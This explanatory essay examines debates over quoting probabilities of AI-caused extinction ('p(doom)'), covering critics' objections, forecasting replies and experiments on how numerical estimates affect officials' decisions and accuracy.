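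By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were giving more attention to how society should prepare for very capable AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL. They describe AI as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want a broad range of defences against AI's risks and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to give people early warning of its effects.

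A more resilient society would be better off whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1% or 10%, so a government can invest in resilience without settling on a number. But it still has to decide how much to spend and whether resilience alone is enough, and the answers may depend on how large the risk is.

### Replies to the critics

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Metaculus's product manager points out that they also make claims about how large risks are. The manager asks how much they think restricting AI would increase existential risk, and what range they mean when they say good policies suit "a range of possible estimates". Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, so these claims are harder to examine without numbers.

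In the reply's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would become more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second thinks it has an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

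The first person's numbers turn out to be inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk, already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

to the overall risk, which is ten times the one in a million they started with. This mistake in the example supports the reply's own argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had just called the risk "negligible".

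The reply also describes how Metaculus forecasts changed before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. News reports at the time conflicted, and some said Russia would not invade. The combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. This is good evidence that numbers can help people follow a developing crisis. It is weaker evidence that they help with extinction risk, since the forecasters were watching troops gather for an event a few weeks away, and many wars had begun in similar ways.

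Unreliable estimates can also be too low, as a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out. The commenter agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can then be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The commenter likes the idea of policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if the risk is high.

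Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of justifying their estimates. That is a reasonable principle for deciding what a government may do when nobody knows the risk. But the claims that the risk is low, or that restrictions would increase it, need separate evidence.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that people treat p(doom) as casual shorthand or as a serious input, whichever is more convenient. In its view, they should either stop using it in expected-value calculations or hold it to the standards of other policy inputs. *Not Even Wrong* also notes that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability for the next pandemic. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, and wait for observable milestones before spending more.

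This advice is sensible, but following it still requires judging probabilities. A government that spends $10 billion on preparing for pandemics must think the expected benefit is at least $10 billion, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Reversible measures and milestones are useful because they let the government begin with a rough judgment and improve it later.

### Do numbers make people overconfident?

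Many critics worry that a number makes a guess look more reliable than it is. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for extinction within a decade "sounds scientific" and lends authority to the claim. Intelligence agencies have long had the same worry about percentages in their reports. If this worry is justified, seeing percentages should make officials more willing to act and less interested in gathering more information.

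In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and about 3,000 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Some participants saw probabilities in words (analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound), while others saw percentages (analysts gave it a 65% chance). The researchers also varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

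| Group | People | Proposals | Change in support for acting when given numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, main group | 208 | All three | −0.10 |
| Officials, second group | 199 | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.81 |
| Online participants | 1,458 | All three | −0.45 |

Seeing numbers reduced support for acting in the second group of officials and among the online participants. The small change in the main group could easily be chance. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for more information. In the second group, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

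For officials, numbers had the clearest effect on the version of the hostage rescue with middling odds, where they reduced the main group's support by 0.92, close to the 0.81 reduction in the second group. None of the main group's other eight results was statistically significant.

One possible reason is that numbers made it easier to combine probabilities. In that version, the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and if they were there, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. In percentages, the chances were 65% and 80%, so the chance of bringing them home was only 52% (0.65 × 0.80). But Friedman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people given numbers thought more carefully about the risks or just disliked basing decisions on numerical judgments.

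The experiment is good evidence against the simple claim that numbers make officials reckless, but we can learn less from it about existential risk estimates. Its percentages were all multiples of five, so it didn't test how people react to 14% instead of 10%, or to very small probabilities. Analysts in the stories also stressed that their judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that people who quote a p(doom) often leave out. Finally, a hostage rescue is clearly the risky option, but people disagree about whether it is riskier to restrict AI or to let companies keep developing it. So even if numbers make people more cautious, we can't tell which AI policy they would then favour.

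A second experiment tested people who *make* estimates. The main group of officials and another 1,561 people online answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values to compare them fairly. Those who gave percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among officials and 11% online. Other ways of converting the phrases reduced the gap to as little as 6% and 4%.

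People who used numbers did worse because they were too confident. Percentages from officials who used numbers averaged 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. The problem was mostly confined to the least accurate participants. Among participants who did better than the median, results with numbers and phrases did not differ significantly.

Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. But even trained forecasters get no feedback about extinction, so we should be wary of extreme estimates such as 0.001% or 99%.

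### Should people stop quoting p(doom)?

Some of the strongest criticism of p(doom) comes from people who are worried about AI. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) calls the term "actively harmful" to discussions of existential risk. King objects that it is vague and doesn't persuade anyone. Most people find both explicit probabilities and extinction from AI strange, so hearing about them together makes both easy to dismiss. Campaigners convinced the public that nuclear war and climate change were dangerous without relying on personal probabilities. King also thinks that a high p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

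King recommends naming the exact event when talking to someone comfortable with probabilities, and otherwise using ordinary language, such as saying that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology.

Another critic who worries about AI objects that p(doom) encourages fatalism, because it treats our own choices as events we can't control. Telling your spouse that there is an 8% chance you will divorce within five years may itself make divorce more likely. Similarly, a leader who says that rival countries will probably not slow down AI development may convince those rivals that slowing down is pointless. Some people also give a low p(doom) because they assume that humanity will be careful. Listeners may take the low number as a sign that care is unnecessary, like the government that used 3.8% when it should have used 20%.

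One reply is that most individuals have very little influence over whether the world ends, so they can forecast it much as they would anything else. That works for most people, but not for heads of government or AI companies, whose forecasts are partly about their own decisions.

The host of a debate show about AI risk regularly asks guests for their p(doom) and defends the question. The host agrees with critics that if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, it would be a waste of time to argue about whether 30% or 70% was better. But more than a third of the guests either reject the question or give a number far outside that range, such as 0.1%. The host estimates that the answer conveys only about one bit of information, but considers that bit important.

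One bit is the information you get from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside it gives you 0.92 bits, so the host's estimate is about right. That information can also matter for decisions. Under the earlier assumptions, the $100 trillion measure is worth its cost for nearly everyone whose estimate is between 10% and 90%, and for nobody whose estimate is 0.1%.

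The host's example is a debate between Max Tegmark, who gave a p(doom) above 90%, and Dean Ball, who gave one below 0.1%. The host found their policy disagreement much easier to understand after hearing these numbers, and thinks the numbers explain it. Policy views could also influence the estimates, since someone who already dislikes regulation has a reason to settle on a low number.

Asking for a number can also reveal how worried someone is. Some AI safety researchers seem cheerful in conversation but think humanity will probably not survive. If you ask them how serious the risk is, they may say "high", but a climate scientist might use the same word about climate change without expecting everyone to die. "Over 50%" is clearer, even if the researcher couldn't justify saying 60% rather than 55%.

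Once people know roughly where they disagree, they can learn more by asking what evidence changed the other person's mind. The critic who compares p(doom) to a remark about divorce imagines a natural pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, learns about a promising safety technique, and moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. Someone who hears only the 90% might become more worried. But the pessimist's odds fell by a factor of eleven, so a listener who started at 10% and found the evidence just as convincing should move to 1%.
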